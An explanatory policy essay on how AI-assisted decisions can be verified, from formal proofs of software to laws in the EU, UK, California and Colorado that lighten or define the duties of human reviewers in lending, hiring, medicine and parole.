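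In 2009 Klein and colleagues published a proof that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification says. They assumed that the hardware and the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, worked correctly. Another project, CompCert, produced a compiler with a proof that it translates programs faithfully. Yang and colleagues tested several compilers, including CompCert, with random programs and reported in 2011 that they had found bugs in all of them. The bugs they found in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover.

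Amazon's cloud division uses a less laborious method for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean, engineers build a working model of Cedar in the proof assistant and prove security properties of the model. They then run the model and the real product on the same inputs and compare the results. The proof applies only to the model, so the product could still behave differently on an untested input.

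The lender could use similar methods on the part of its software that calculates debt ratios. If the lender specified precisely that the program must count half of any shared mortgage, a proof could show that the program never applies the faulty rule, whatever the application. The proof would not help the woman whose salary someone mistyped, because the program would calculate correctly from the mistyped figure of £2,400.

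### A procedure for AI-produced research

Eigner and colleagues generalise this problem beyond mathematics and software. They separate the claim a researcher makes, the artefact a computer runs (such as a formal theorem or a statistical script) and the verdict the computer returns. Good tools make the verdict a reliable guide to the artefact, but not to the claim. In the loan case, the claim is that the applicant's repayments exceed 40% of her income, the artefact is a calculation that uses £2,400, and the verdict is 42%. The arithmetic is correct, but the artefact misrepresents the claim.

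Under their framework, a person first states the claims and what would count as success, and nobody may change the claims once testing starts. Several tools then check each claim, and each must work from the original wording, because a misreading copied from one tool to the next would make them all agree. The system also translates every artefact literally back into ordinary language so that someone can compare it with the claim. An audit looks for mismatches, partly by changing one condition at a time. If a check still passes without a condition that ought to matter, it never used that condition. People choose between ambiguous readings, decide what to do about mismatches, and accept or reject the final verdicts.

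In a small demonstration, one claim was that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ, for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the system tested two readings. Lean proved the claim false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded, but only the author could say which was meant.

Eigner and colleagues demonstrated the framework on two claims but did not carry out the audit on them. They have not measured how many mismatches the framework catches or how much of people's time it takes. The same AI wrote the instructions for all the tools, so it could misread a claim the same way each time, and the agreement between tools would then be falsely reassuring. Eigner and colleagues cite a proof by Bastounis and colleagues that no algorithm can always tell whether a translation into formal language is faithful, so more automation cannot remove this risk entirely.

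### Hiring and parole

All these methods need a claim precise enough to be right or wrong. "This candidate is the best person for the job" is not that precise, because it depends on how the candidate would perform and which qualities the employer values. A parole board has to weigh a prisoner's chance of reoffending against the harm of keeping them in prison, and no specification determines the right answer. Eigner and colleagues make the same point about statistics, where agreement between two programs shows that the calculation is right for the chosen plan but doesn't show whether the plan suits the question.

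Much of what goes into such decisions can still be checked. An employer can confirm a candidate's licence with the body that issued it, recalculate a test score, or submit the same CV under a different name to see whether the ranking changes. In 2017 the lawyer Rebecca Wexler described a parole case that badly needed such a check. A New York board had refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, whose record of rehabilitation was almost perfect, after a tool called COMPAS gave him a high risk score. He found that one of the answers used to calculate the score was wrong. The company treated the weights as a trade secret, so he could not show how much the error had mattered and could not persuade anyone to correct it. Recalculating the score with the right answer would have shown the effect at once. The board released him when he appeared again in 2017, although the score had not been corrected.

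Only other people can repeat the judgement. An employer could give a second panel the same files without the AI's ranking and see whether it chooses the same candidates. Frequent disagreement would show that the result depends heavily on who chooses. Agreement would not prove the choices right, since both panels might share a prejudice.

Risk scores can also be checked against outcomes across a group. If a parole tool gives 100 people a 20% chance each of reoffending and the board releases them all, about 20 should reoffend. If 50 do, the tool underestimates risk for that group. As with refused loans, though, the test cannot cover the people the board refused to release.

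## Laws under which a human reviewer lightens the duty to verify

Lawmakers often want a person to make decisions that call for judgement. Many then set looser requirements for the software that advises that person, because they assume the person will catch its mistakes. Some laws exempt a system from a rule entirely if a human reviewer is involved, which removes duties to notify people, explain results or obtain approval. Under others, the rule still applies but the organisation may test the system less.

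Legal texts show what lawmakers have been willing to assume about human reviewers and which verification requirements they relaxed in return, but they cannot show whether reviewers catch errors.

| Text | What the person does | What becomes lighter |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Takes part in the decision | Limits on solely automated decisions |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Understands and analyses the output, and can change the decision | Duties to give notice, an opt-out and an explanation |
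| 21st Century Cures Act (US) | Can independently review the basis for a recommendation | Regulation as a medical device |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) (EU) | Makes the assessment that the software prepares or checks | Duties for high-risk systems |
| Draft Annex 22 (EU) | Decides with a model's input | The amount of testing |

### Decisions "based solely" on software

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Organisations can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. They must usually let the person ask for human intervention, express their view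 and contest the decision.

If the lender were in the EU, Article 22 would apply if its software refused the applicant by itself, but not if an employee made the decision with the software's help. In the second case, she would have no right under Article 22 to have a person look at her case, presumably because a person already has. She would keep her other rights under the GDPR, including the right to have the £2,400 figure corrected, but she would first have to find out that the lender had used it.

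European regulators do not count a token gesture as human involvement, but to apply that standard they must find out what the employee did. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach in a case involving SCHUFA, a credit agency. A lender had refused a woman in Germany a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it withheld the details as a trade secret and said its customers made the decisions.

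The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refuse an applicant whose score is too low. On a narrower reading of Article 22, the woman could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had made no decision, and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

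The test under this ruling is how far the score determined the result, which an outsider can measure. A lender that refuses 99% of low scorers draws strongly on the score, whether its staff approve the results without checking or the score is excellent. A regulator therefore doesn't have to work out why staff rarely override it. But the Court set no percentage, and the case involved a score that one company had supplied to another. It is less clear whether the same reasoning applies when a lender's employee approves a recommendation from the lender's own software.

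The ruling also does not require anyone to verify the score. Human intervention is one of the main safeguards in Article 22, so the article remedies insufficient human review by adding more of it.

### California's three-part test

In November 2024, California's privacy regulator proposed a rule covering technology that would "substantially facilitate" human decisions, which could have included a ranking that an employer's recruiters relied on heavily. The final version covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement.

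Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes the three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If a reviewer meets all three conditions, the business avoids several duties that apply to significant decisions, such as those about jobs, pay or healthcare. Without such a reviewer, the business must notify people before it uses the technology, let them opt out unless an exception applies, explain its use on request, and provide an appeal with human review (Thompson Coburn, 2026). One exception to the opt-out covers businesses that offer a human appeal, so human review after the decision can also lighten the duties.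 The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these requirements.

Taken literally, the condition about analysing other information is demanding, since a recruiter who reads only the ranking and not the CVs has not met it. But the three conditions concern what reviewers know, do and are allowed to do, not how often they are right. The business also makes the initial judgement about whether its reviewers qualify. If it decides they do, these rules don't require it to tell applicants about the software, so applicants are unlikely to know there is anything to challenge. An article in the National Law Review tells businesses that enough human involvement lets them avoid "burdensome compliance activities".

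The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) calls use without any human involvement "higher-risk". The agency says the narrower definition balances privacy against simpler implementation and brings California closer to other jurisdictions. It does not justify the change with evidence that reviewers catch errors, but it says it may revisit the definition.

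California's rules require little verification even for fully automated decisions. The agency dropped a requirement that businesses identify certain evaluations of the technology in their risk assessments, along with language about evaluating the need for human involvement. A business may now consider procedures to ensure that the technology works as intended, but does not have to adopt them. Having a human reviewer therefore mostly relieves a business of duties to give people notice and a choice, because it already had few duties to test the technology.

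### Clinical software that a doctor can check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded certain software for health professionals from the legal definition of a device. FDA's non-binding interpretation of the law, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), lists four conditions for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines. It must support a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

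Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers remains a device. A program that suggests an antibiotic could therefore be exempt when a doctor reads the suggestion and regulated when the patient does. The program is equally accurate in both cases, and the law treats them differently only because Congress expected the doctor to notice a bad suggestion.

"Independently" here means that doctors use their own judgement, whether or not they have independent evidence. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe, in plain language, the method behind the recommendations, the data, the results of clinical validation and any missing information about the patient. This information helps doctors decide how far to trust the product, but most of it comes from the developer. If the product is exempt, the FDA does not check the validation before doctors use it. Doctors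 can compare a recommendation with primary evidence by examining the patient or reading the file, but they cannot rerun the clinical studies.

The FDA issued the current guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from earlier that month. Both relaxed a 2022 policy under which software that gave a single specific recommendation, or a risk score for a particular disease, generally counted as a device. The FDA still reads the law as exempting only software that offers options and does not direct the doctor. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency now does not intend to enforce device requirements. Its examples include software that recommends one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history, and software that predicts the long-term risk of heart disease.

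This change requires more of the reviewer. A doctor who sees three suitable antibiotics at least has to choose between them, but a doctor who sees only one can accept it without comparing options. The developer's software also has to recognise correctly that only one option is suitable, and it may be wrong about that.

The FDA is stricter about urgent decisions. Software for critical, time-sensitive tasks does not qualify for the exemption, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The agency also warns that automation bias increases under time pressure. A tool that predicts heart trouble over several years may therefore escape regulation, while a similar tool that predicts it over the next 24 hours remains regulated as a device. Likewise, software that recommends care for chronic back pain may be exempt, but software that does so for back pain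 after an accident is not.

The FDA's text is the only one of the five that withholds an exemption because the reviewer would have too little time. But in the trial with doctors in Pakistan, planted errors in a chatbot's advice lowered participants' scores even though they had more than 12 minutes per case. The FDA also judges software by the task its developer intends it for, not by conditions in a particular clinic, so a tool for routine prescriptions can qualify for the exemption even if some doctors spend only a few seconds on each prescription.

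### Preparatory and checking tools

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates "high-risk" systems more heavily, including many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. The developer of such a system must manage risks, control data quality, document the system, make it appropriately accurate and, under Article 14, design it so that people can oversee it. Article 6(3) exempts a system in these areas if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

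A system qualifies if it meets at least one of four conditions. It can perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents. It can improve work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter. It can look for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, as long as it does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. Or it can do preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or translating files.

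Systems that profile people, which includes evaluating their finances or performance at work, are always high-risk. The lender's software would therefore not qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3), even if the lender added an employee. This makes the exemption harder to exploit than California's test.

The exemption for preparatory work is harder to justify. Suppose the lender used separate software to read salaries from payslips and enter them in the application. The software's developer could reasonably call this a preparatory task and exempt it. But if the software read £4,200 as £2,400, it would determine the result as surely as the typist did, and an employee who saw only the finished application could not detect the error. A summary that leaves out a favourable fact has the same effect. Whether a tool materially influences a decision depends partly on whether anyone checks the original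 documents.

The exemption for tools that check past decisions is better justified. In one of the Act's examples, software looks for grades that depart from a teacher's usual pattern. The teacher has already marked the work without seeing the software's answer, so the teacher's judgment is independent in a way that ordinary review is not. The main danger is that teachers who expect the software to catch inconsistencies will mark less carefully.

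Developers decide for themselves whether their system is exempt. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires them to document their reasons, register the system and show the documents to regulators on request. Regulators can therefore at least find out who has claimed the exemption, which California's agency cannot easily do.

### Less testing in medicine factories

European rules on good manufacturing practice set out how companies must make medicines so that each batch is safe and consistent. A draft annex on AI is unusually explicit about accepting human review in place of some testing. *Annex 22*, as published by PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, refers in two clauses to cases in which a model provides input to a human decision and "the effort to test such model has been diminished".

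The draft calls for extensive testing of a model that, for example, accepts or rejects vials of vaccine based on camera images. The manufacturer must set pass marks in advance, and the model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so someone has to measure that process first. The test cases must cover rare variations as well as common ones, and the manufacturer must verify their labels, perhaps by having several experts label them independently. Developers must not have used the test cases to build the model.

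If an inspector makes the final decision on each vial, the manufacturer may test the model less, though the draft does not say how much less. Clause 3.3 then requires the manufacturer to describe the inspector's responsibility and monitor their training and consistency "like any other manual process". That can be a serious requirement, because existing EU rules for sterile medicines make people who inspect containers by eye requalify at least once a year on samples that include known defects. An organisation that tested the people who review its AI's decisions in the same way would learn how many errors they miss.

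Clause 10.5 adds that the manufacturer should keep records. For critical processes or lightly tested models, this may mean "a consistent review and/or test of every output". Testing every output could amount to verification, for instance if a laboratory analysed each sample again. But the "and/or" also allows review without testing, which might only mean that someone looked at the model's answer and agreed.

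*What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a Pharmaceutical Online column by the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a case in which people reviewed each output but missed a pattern of errors. A drug company used an AI tool to classify the seriousness of manufacturing incidents, and its quality team approved each classification. Months later, a comparison between sites showed that the tool had never rated an incident at one site as high risk, although some should have been.

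The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, while the neglected site did packaging. When a report lacked words such as "sterile", the tool rated it low or medium. Each rating had looked plausible to the people who approved it. The company relied on these approvals, but a test on incidents from the packaging site could have exposed the fault before anyone used the tool there. Bhandari, who was advising the company, does not name it or say how many incidents there were, so the case cannot show how common such failures are.

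Manufacturers do not yet have to follow the annex. The consultation closed on 7 October 2025 with about 1,300 comments, and Bhandari reported on 4 November 2026 that the text was still a draft. The European Medicines Agency's inspectors had set a target of the last quarter of 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA*, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027 as the expected publication date.

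The most important open question is whether the final annex will allow large language models in critical tasks. Under the draft, companies should not use them for such tasks, even with a human in the loop. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* (2026) reports that many respondents opposed a categorical ban and wanted rules based on risk. The agency then held a workshop on how manufacturers might use such models safely. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) lists the questions it put to experts, including whether human oversight is enough to ensure accuracy, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for these models under any combination of oversight and technical safeguards. If the final text drops the ban, reviewers may have to compensate for models that are much harder to test than a camera that sorts vials.

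### Green's objections

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined the assumption behind such laws before most of these texts existed. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) covers 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasised that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice. Seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

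His first objection is that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. An organisation can escape a limit on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Giving officials discretion does not solve the problem, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and American judges who departed from risk scores often made matters worse. Green found that none of the policies precisely defined "meaningful" review. The policies suggested that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information, but he argues that these conditions are either unlikely to improve decisions or very hard to achieve.

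California has since written much the same three ideas into a legal definition. This partly addresses Green's complaint about vagueness, but not his doubt about whether such reviewers make better decisions.

The second objection is political. Green argues that promising human oversight makes flawed algorithms acceptable to the public and lets agencies and vendors shift blame to front-line staff. The developer of COMPAS, the risk tool used in Glenn Rodríguez's parole case, acknowledged that the tool could make mistakes and said staff should be encouraged to override it where appropriate. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. New York's parole board also had discretion, but that did not help Rodríguez get a wrong answer in his assessment corrected.

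Green's first objection goes a little too far. The evidence supports the claim that reviewers are unreliable, but not that they are useless. He cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and later research found that about one bail judge in ten outperformed the algorithm when departing from it. His 41 documents are also not a representative sample. Ten of them concern two types of risk tool that he chose because they were controversial, and all ten emphasise discretion.

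His second objection is harder to test, because nobody knows what agencies would have done without a reviewer to point to. They might have tested the software properly, abandoned it or used it anyway. But the wording of Annex 22 and the advice of California's lawyers support him on the important point that organisations can treat a reviewer as a reason to do less of something else.

Green proposes two-stage "institutional oversight" rather than abolishing human review and letting algorithms decide alone. A government agency would first have to justify in writing its use of an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, with evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the planned oversight works. It would then publish the justification and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it. If the evidence was not good enough, adding a human reviewer would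 not make the algorithm acceptable.

If Michigan's unemployment agency had had to publish its method before using it to find fraud, lawyers for the unemployed could have pointed out that averaging wages over a quarter makes honest people look guilty. But a public review can catch only what an agency discloses, and few members of the public can assess a complex model. The proposal would also delay good systems.

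### The case for exemptions

Businesses made the cost argument most forcefully in California. Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports fears that the draft regulations would cover spreadsheets, calculators and other ordinary software that merely assists people. Governor Gavin Newsom urged the regulator not to stifle the industry. CalChamber (2025), which represents California businesses, argued that the draft would create unnecessary burdens and exceeded the agency's legal powers. It wanted the opt-out limited to significant decisions made without human involvement.

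The worry about spreadsheets is reasonable. If every tool that helps with a decision triggered the same duties, businesses would document calculators with money they could have spent testing the systems most likely to do harm. A rule needs a limit, and it is easier to establish whether a person makes the decision than how dangerous a piece of software is.

A second argument is that doctors can use their professional judgement. They are trained, can lose their licence and usually have the patient in front of them. They can see that someone is too frail for a treatment the guidelines recommend, which a regulator testing the software in advance cannot do. The FDA's examples of exempt software include warnings about drug interactions and drug allergies. A doctor can check such a warning against the patient's record in seconds, so the FDA has much less need to check the software first.

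Exemptions also get useful tools to people sooner. A warning system that is still awaiting approval can't help a patient whose doctor overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs. An imperfect tool can be better than none, as it was for the students in the flight simulator.

These are good reasons to exempt tools whose mistakes are easy for a reviewer to see or do little harm, but weaker reasons to exempt a tool simply because it has a reviewer. An allergy warning is easy to check when it appears, but a doctor who has come to rely on such warnings may not look for an allergy that the software misses. And even a highly skilled professional who sees cases one at a time cannot see a false pattern across hundreds of them, like the one Bhandari found.

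An exemption that depends only on human involvement can also put heavier duties on the employer with the safer system. Suppose one employer in California tests its hiring software thoroughly and lets it decide alone, and the software gets 50 of 10,000 decisions wrong. A rival uses untested software that gets 500 of 10,000 wrong, and its reviewers share many of the software's mistakes. On the figures from the earlier lending example, with a correlation of 0.5, the reviewers would miss about 377 of those errors. If the rival's reviewers meet the three-part test, only the first employer has to notify applicants and explain how it used the software.

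## Rules on what a human review must consist of

If having a reviewer relieves an employer of other duties, regulators need a way to tell whether the reviewer examined the decision or only signed it. Many older laws describe the review with little more than the word "meaningful". Newer laws and court rulings set out what the reviewer must know, examine or have the power to do. In the Netherlands and Colorado, an organisation may have to prove that a real review took place.

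### The aware overseer in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly binds the developers of high-risk systems. They must build each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias.

Everything on this list concerns the system. Article 14 does not require anyone to open the payslip, so an employee at the lender could understand the software well, know all about automation bias, have a working override button, and still approve the refusal based on £2,400.

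Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest safeguard on the list. In experiments, bad advice still swayed doctors trained to evaluate AI output and recruiters warned about a biased system.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A regulator could read "support" to include enough time, but the article doesn't mention time or require deployers to measure how many errors their overseers catch. A deployer that controls the input data must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This helps prevent the use of the wrong kind of data but does little to prevent a single error such as a mistyped salary, which the GDPR's separate rule on accuracy covers.

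High-risk systems must record events automatically, and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. An employer that rejected a candidate in January could therefore delete the logs in July, and nobody could re-run the case if the candidate complained in August.

The Act relies more on validating the system than on the person overseeing it. Developers must test a high-risk system against measures they set in advance and state its accuracy in the instructions. These and the other duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

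### Two people for each face match

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The system's log must record who they were.

This is the only part of Article 14 that requires anyone to verify an output. The two people can compare the photographs, which are primary evidence, and "separately" suggests that the second should not simply agree with the first. But the Act does not require the deployer to hide the software's result from either of them. Both start from a match that a machine has proposed, as the FBI's verifiers did with Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint.

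Suppose each of the two checkers wrongly confirms 20% of the software's false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both confirm 4% of false matches. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, because the same lookalikes fool them both, both confirm 12%. A deployer could lower the correlation by showing each checker several similar faces without marking the one the software chose.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police forces and border agencies are among the main users of such systems, so the people most likely to need this protection may not get it.

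### Uber's team in Kraków

European data protection authorities set their own standard before the AI Act existed, in guidelines revised in 2018. They wrote that the person overseeing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. For the lender, that would include the payslip. In 2025 the Dutch authority consulted on more detailed guidance, warning that time pressure or a confusing screen can undermine an employee's intervention.

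Dutch courts have applied the idea in a case against Uber, which had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud after its software flagged them. The drivers argued that the decisions were fully automated. Uber replied that a specialist team in Kraków investigated such signals and that two of its members had to agree before the company closed an account. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in March 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in April 2023 that Uber had failed to show that the team's involvement was much more than symbolic.

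The procedure Uber described sounds stronger than most because two trained people had to agree, as they must under the AI Act's rule on biometric matches. The appeal court wanted evidence of what those people had done in the drivers' cases. Only Uber could have supplied it, because the drivers could see only the messages the company had sent them.

The ruling concerned what Uber had to explain to the drivers. It did not establish whether the drivers had committed fraud. A company with excellent records of its reviewers' work could pass the same test and still be wrong about a driver, but records of what the reviewers looked at would at least let the driver point out what was missed.

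### Britain's new articles

On 5 February 2026 the UK replaced Article 22 of its version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations now have more freedom to let software make significant decisions alone, except where the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. They must tell people about these automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

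These safeguards apply to decisions "based solely on automated processing", which Article 22A defines as decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The article does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. The lender's software profiles applicants, which makes an employee's quick approval less likely to count as meaningful involvement.

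Under Article 22D, ministers can decide by regulation whether particular kinds of case have meaningful human involvement. They could rule that a review does not qualify if the reviewer has not seen the original documents. They could also rule that a lighter form of sign-off qualifies, and people affected by those decisions would then lose the safeguards.

The Information Commissioner's general guidance on AI, first written for the old Article 22, is more specific. It says reviewers should weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. They should also have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. An employee who followed this advice would look at more than the screen, but "input data" is ambiguous in the loan case. The software's input was £2,400, a figure someone typed from a payslip, and the employee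 has to go back to the payslip itself.

If the refusal counts as automated, the applicant can contest it and submit the payslip herself, which would probably correct the mistake. But Article 22C does not specify what the person who intervenes must examine, and it helps only an applicant who suspects that the figure is wrong.

### The duty to inquire

British public bodies, unlike private lenders, have a further duty to inform themselves adequately before deciding. In 1976 the Education Secretary ordered the council in Tameside, near Manchester, to go ahead with a school reorganisation that its newly elected leaders had abandoned. The House of Lords held the order unlawful. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it.

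Applied to AI, the argument is that an official has not taken reasonable steps if they adopt a system's recommendation without finding out what it was based on, or whether anyone has tested the system on similar cases. Ministers have always relied on advice and do not have to read every document, but their briefing must include the facts that the law requires them to consider. An AI summary that omits one of those facts, however fluent, leaves the official in the same legal position as a briefing with the same omission.

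*Tameside* sets a low standard, though. Judges let the public body decide how much to investigate, and they intervene only if no reasonable authority would have been satisfied with what the body knew. An official might meet the standard by relying on a well-designed validation of the system, without opening any files. That could be the better choice where the main danger is a faulty rule rather than a typing error.

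A 2020 Court of Appeal ruling on live facial recognition shows how a more demanding duty can work. Edward Bridges, a campaigner in Cardiff, had challenged South Wales Police over its use of the technology. The court held that the force had breached its duty to consider equality because it had never tried to find out, directly or through independent verification, whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force pointed out that officers checked each match before acting on it, but the court did not think this was enough, since people also make mistakes. The court also held that the manufacturer's secrecy about its training data did not release the police from their duty.

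In *Bridges*, the judges refused to accept a human check of individual matches as a substitute for testing the system. The decision rests on equality law and not on *Tameside*, so it does not settle what an official must ask about accuracy in general.

### What Colorado's statute asks of a reviewer

Colorado has gone furthest in defining a review. In May 2026 its legislature replaced a 2024 AI law that had never taken effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the governor signed the bill 13 days after it was introduced. The new Act covers decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and public services from 1 January 2027, with partial exemptions for insurers and healthcare bodies.

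Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines meaningful human review as review by someone with the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained, must consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and must not "default to the system output". They must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of input used and the principal factors that produced the output. Developers do not have to disclose source code or other trade secrets.

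This definition differs from Article 14 of the AI Act by requiring the reviewer to consider primary evidence. A reviewer at a Colorado lender who read only the recommendation and its explanation would not meet this requirement, however carefully they read.

The Act does not define primary evidence, and a lender might claim that the application form in its database qualifies. The word "available" also makes it unclear whether the reviewer must ask for a payslip that the applicant never supplied, although Michigan's fraud cases often depended on weekly wage records that nobody had yet requested.

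It is harder to establish whether a reviewer "defaulted" than whether they opened a document, since they may have good reasons to agree with the software. Deployers must keep records for three years, much longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum, but only those reasonably necessary to show compliance. The Act's examples are version numbers, lists of changes to the software and documents about changes made to reduce risks, which would not be enough to re-run a decision.

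The Act also excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review of administrative processing. This leaves the same gap for misleading summaries as the EU's exemption for preparatory work.

Colorado strengthened the review while dropping most of the testing. The 2024 law, which the law firm Fisher Phillips calls a bias audit law in *Colorado Moves to Replace AI Bias Audit Law with New Transparency Framework*, would have made deployers assess the impact of high-risk systems. The 2026 Act makes developers describe their systems' known limitations, but it does not make them or deployers look for unknown ones, such as a bias against self-employed applicants.

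### A score that somebody saw

Most of the Act's duties apply only if a system "materially influences" a decision, which means that its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. An employer can always dispute the second condition by claiming that its manager would have rejected the candidate anyway.

The state's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that deal with this by reversing the burden of proof. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, the state presumes material influence if a system produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". The employer can rebut this, but it needs evidence that the person who made the decision:

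- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the system's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority and the subject expertise to conduct their own review

Evidence that the employer made a decision at odds with the output also counts.

Rule 6.3 applies this to hiring. If a manager looks at each candidate's AI score while deciding, the presumption applies even if the manager also looks at work samples and interviews each candidate. The employer can probably rebut the presumption if it has evidence of the manager's review. It cannot do so if the manager hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

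The manager in the first version has examined primary evidence, the interviews and samples, from which someone who knows the job can form a judgement. That would have come close to independent reproduction if the manager had not seen the scores. The rule as quoted does not distinguish between a manager who opens the scores before the first interview and one who opens them after writing down a ranking. The first manager may spend the interview looking for reasons to agree with the machine. An employer that wanted strong evidence would have managers record their own ranking, with the date and time, before seeing the scores.

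The example also has the manager interview everyone. Suppose instead that 200 people apply, the software ranks them and the manager interviews only the top ten. The employer then has evidence of independent review only for those ten. It would struggle to show that the ranking did not materially influence the rejection of the other 190, who are the people most affected by it.

Disagreement with the software is an odd item on the list. It shows that the manager was not bound by the score, which is what the state wants to know at this stage, but not that the manager was right. The bail judges whose overrides made matters worse could have produced the same kind of evidence. An employer that asked its managers to overrule the software occasionally, just to create this evidence, would make its hiring worse.

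An employer that rebuts the presumption also avoids most of the Act's requirements. The system no longer counts as covered, so the rejected candidate has no right under the Act to learn that the employer used it or to ask for a review. California's three-part test has the same effect, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that Colorado's law can also cover a system that guides or assists a decision. A recruiter who properly reads the CVs alongside the ranking takes the software outside California's rules, but in Colorado this gives the employer an argument that it must support with evidence.

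### The review a rejected applicant can request

If the employer does not rebut the presumption, a rejected candidate gets further rights. According to Staney, the employer has 30 days to explain what part the system played and 15 days to answer a request for more information. A candidate who asks for human review must get confirmation within 10 days and a completed review within 45. Under the rules, AI "may not assist" in that review.

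This ban deals with a problem that more training cannot solve. A busy reviewer might otherwise ask a language model to summarise the file and suggest whether to uphold the refusal, and models tend to share one another's errors. The ban costs something too. Separate software that read the payslips and recalculated the ratio would be a cheap and fairly independent check, and the lender may have to do that work by hand. (The reviewer can presumably still use a calculator, since the Act expressly excludes calculators from its definition of automated decision-making technology.)

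For the applicant with the mistyped salary, the requested review is a much better check than the original approval, because a trained person has to consider the payslip, has weeks to do it and cannot delegate this to another model. To catch the faulty mortgage rule, the reviewer would have to apply the lending policy afresh, and the statute's word "considers" does not quite require that. The statute also does not stop the lender from giving the case back to the employee who approved the refusal.

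The right is heavily qualified, because the Act requires deployers to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender could argue that half an hour of skilled work costs more than a small loan would earn. But few people are likely to ask for a review. If the lender refuses 3,000 of its 10,000 applicants and 1% of those request one, it has 30 cases to reconsider, or about 15 hours of work. The other 2,970 get nothing from the review. If the reviewer discovers a faulty rule, the statute does not require the lender to look for other people the rule has harmed.

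Enforcement will be modest at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and until 2030 deployers will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general acts. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

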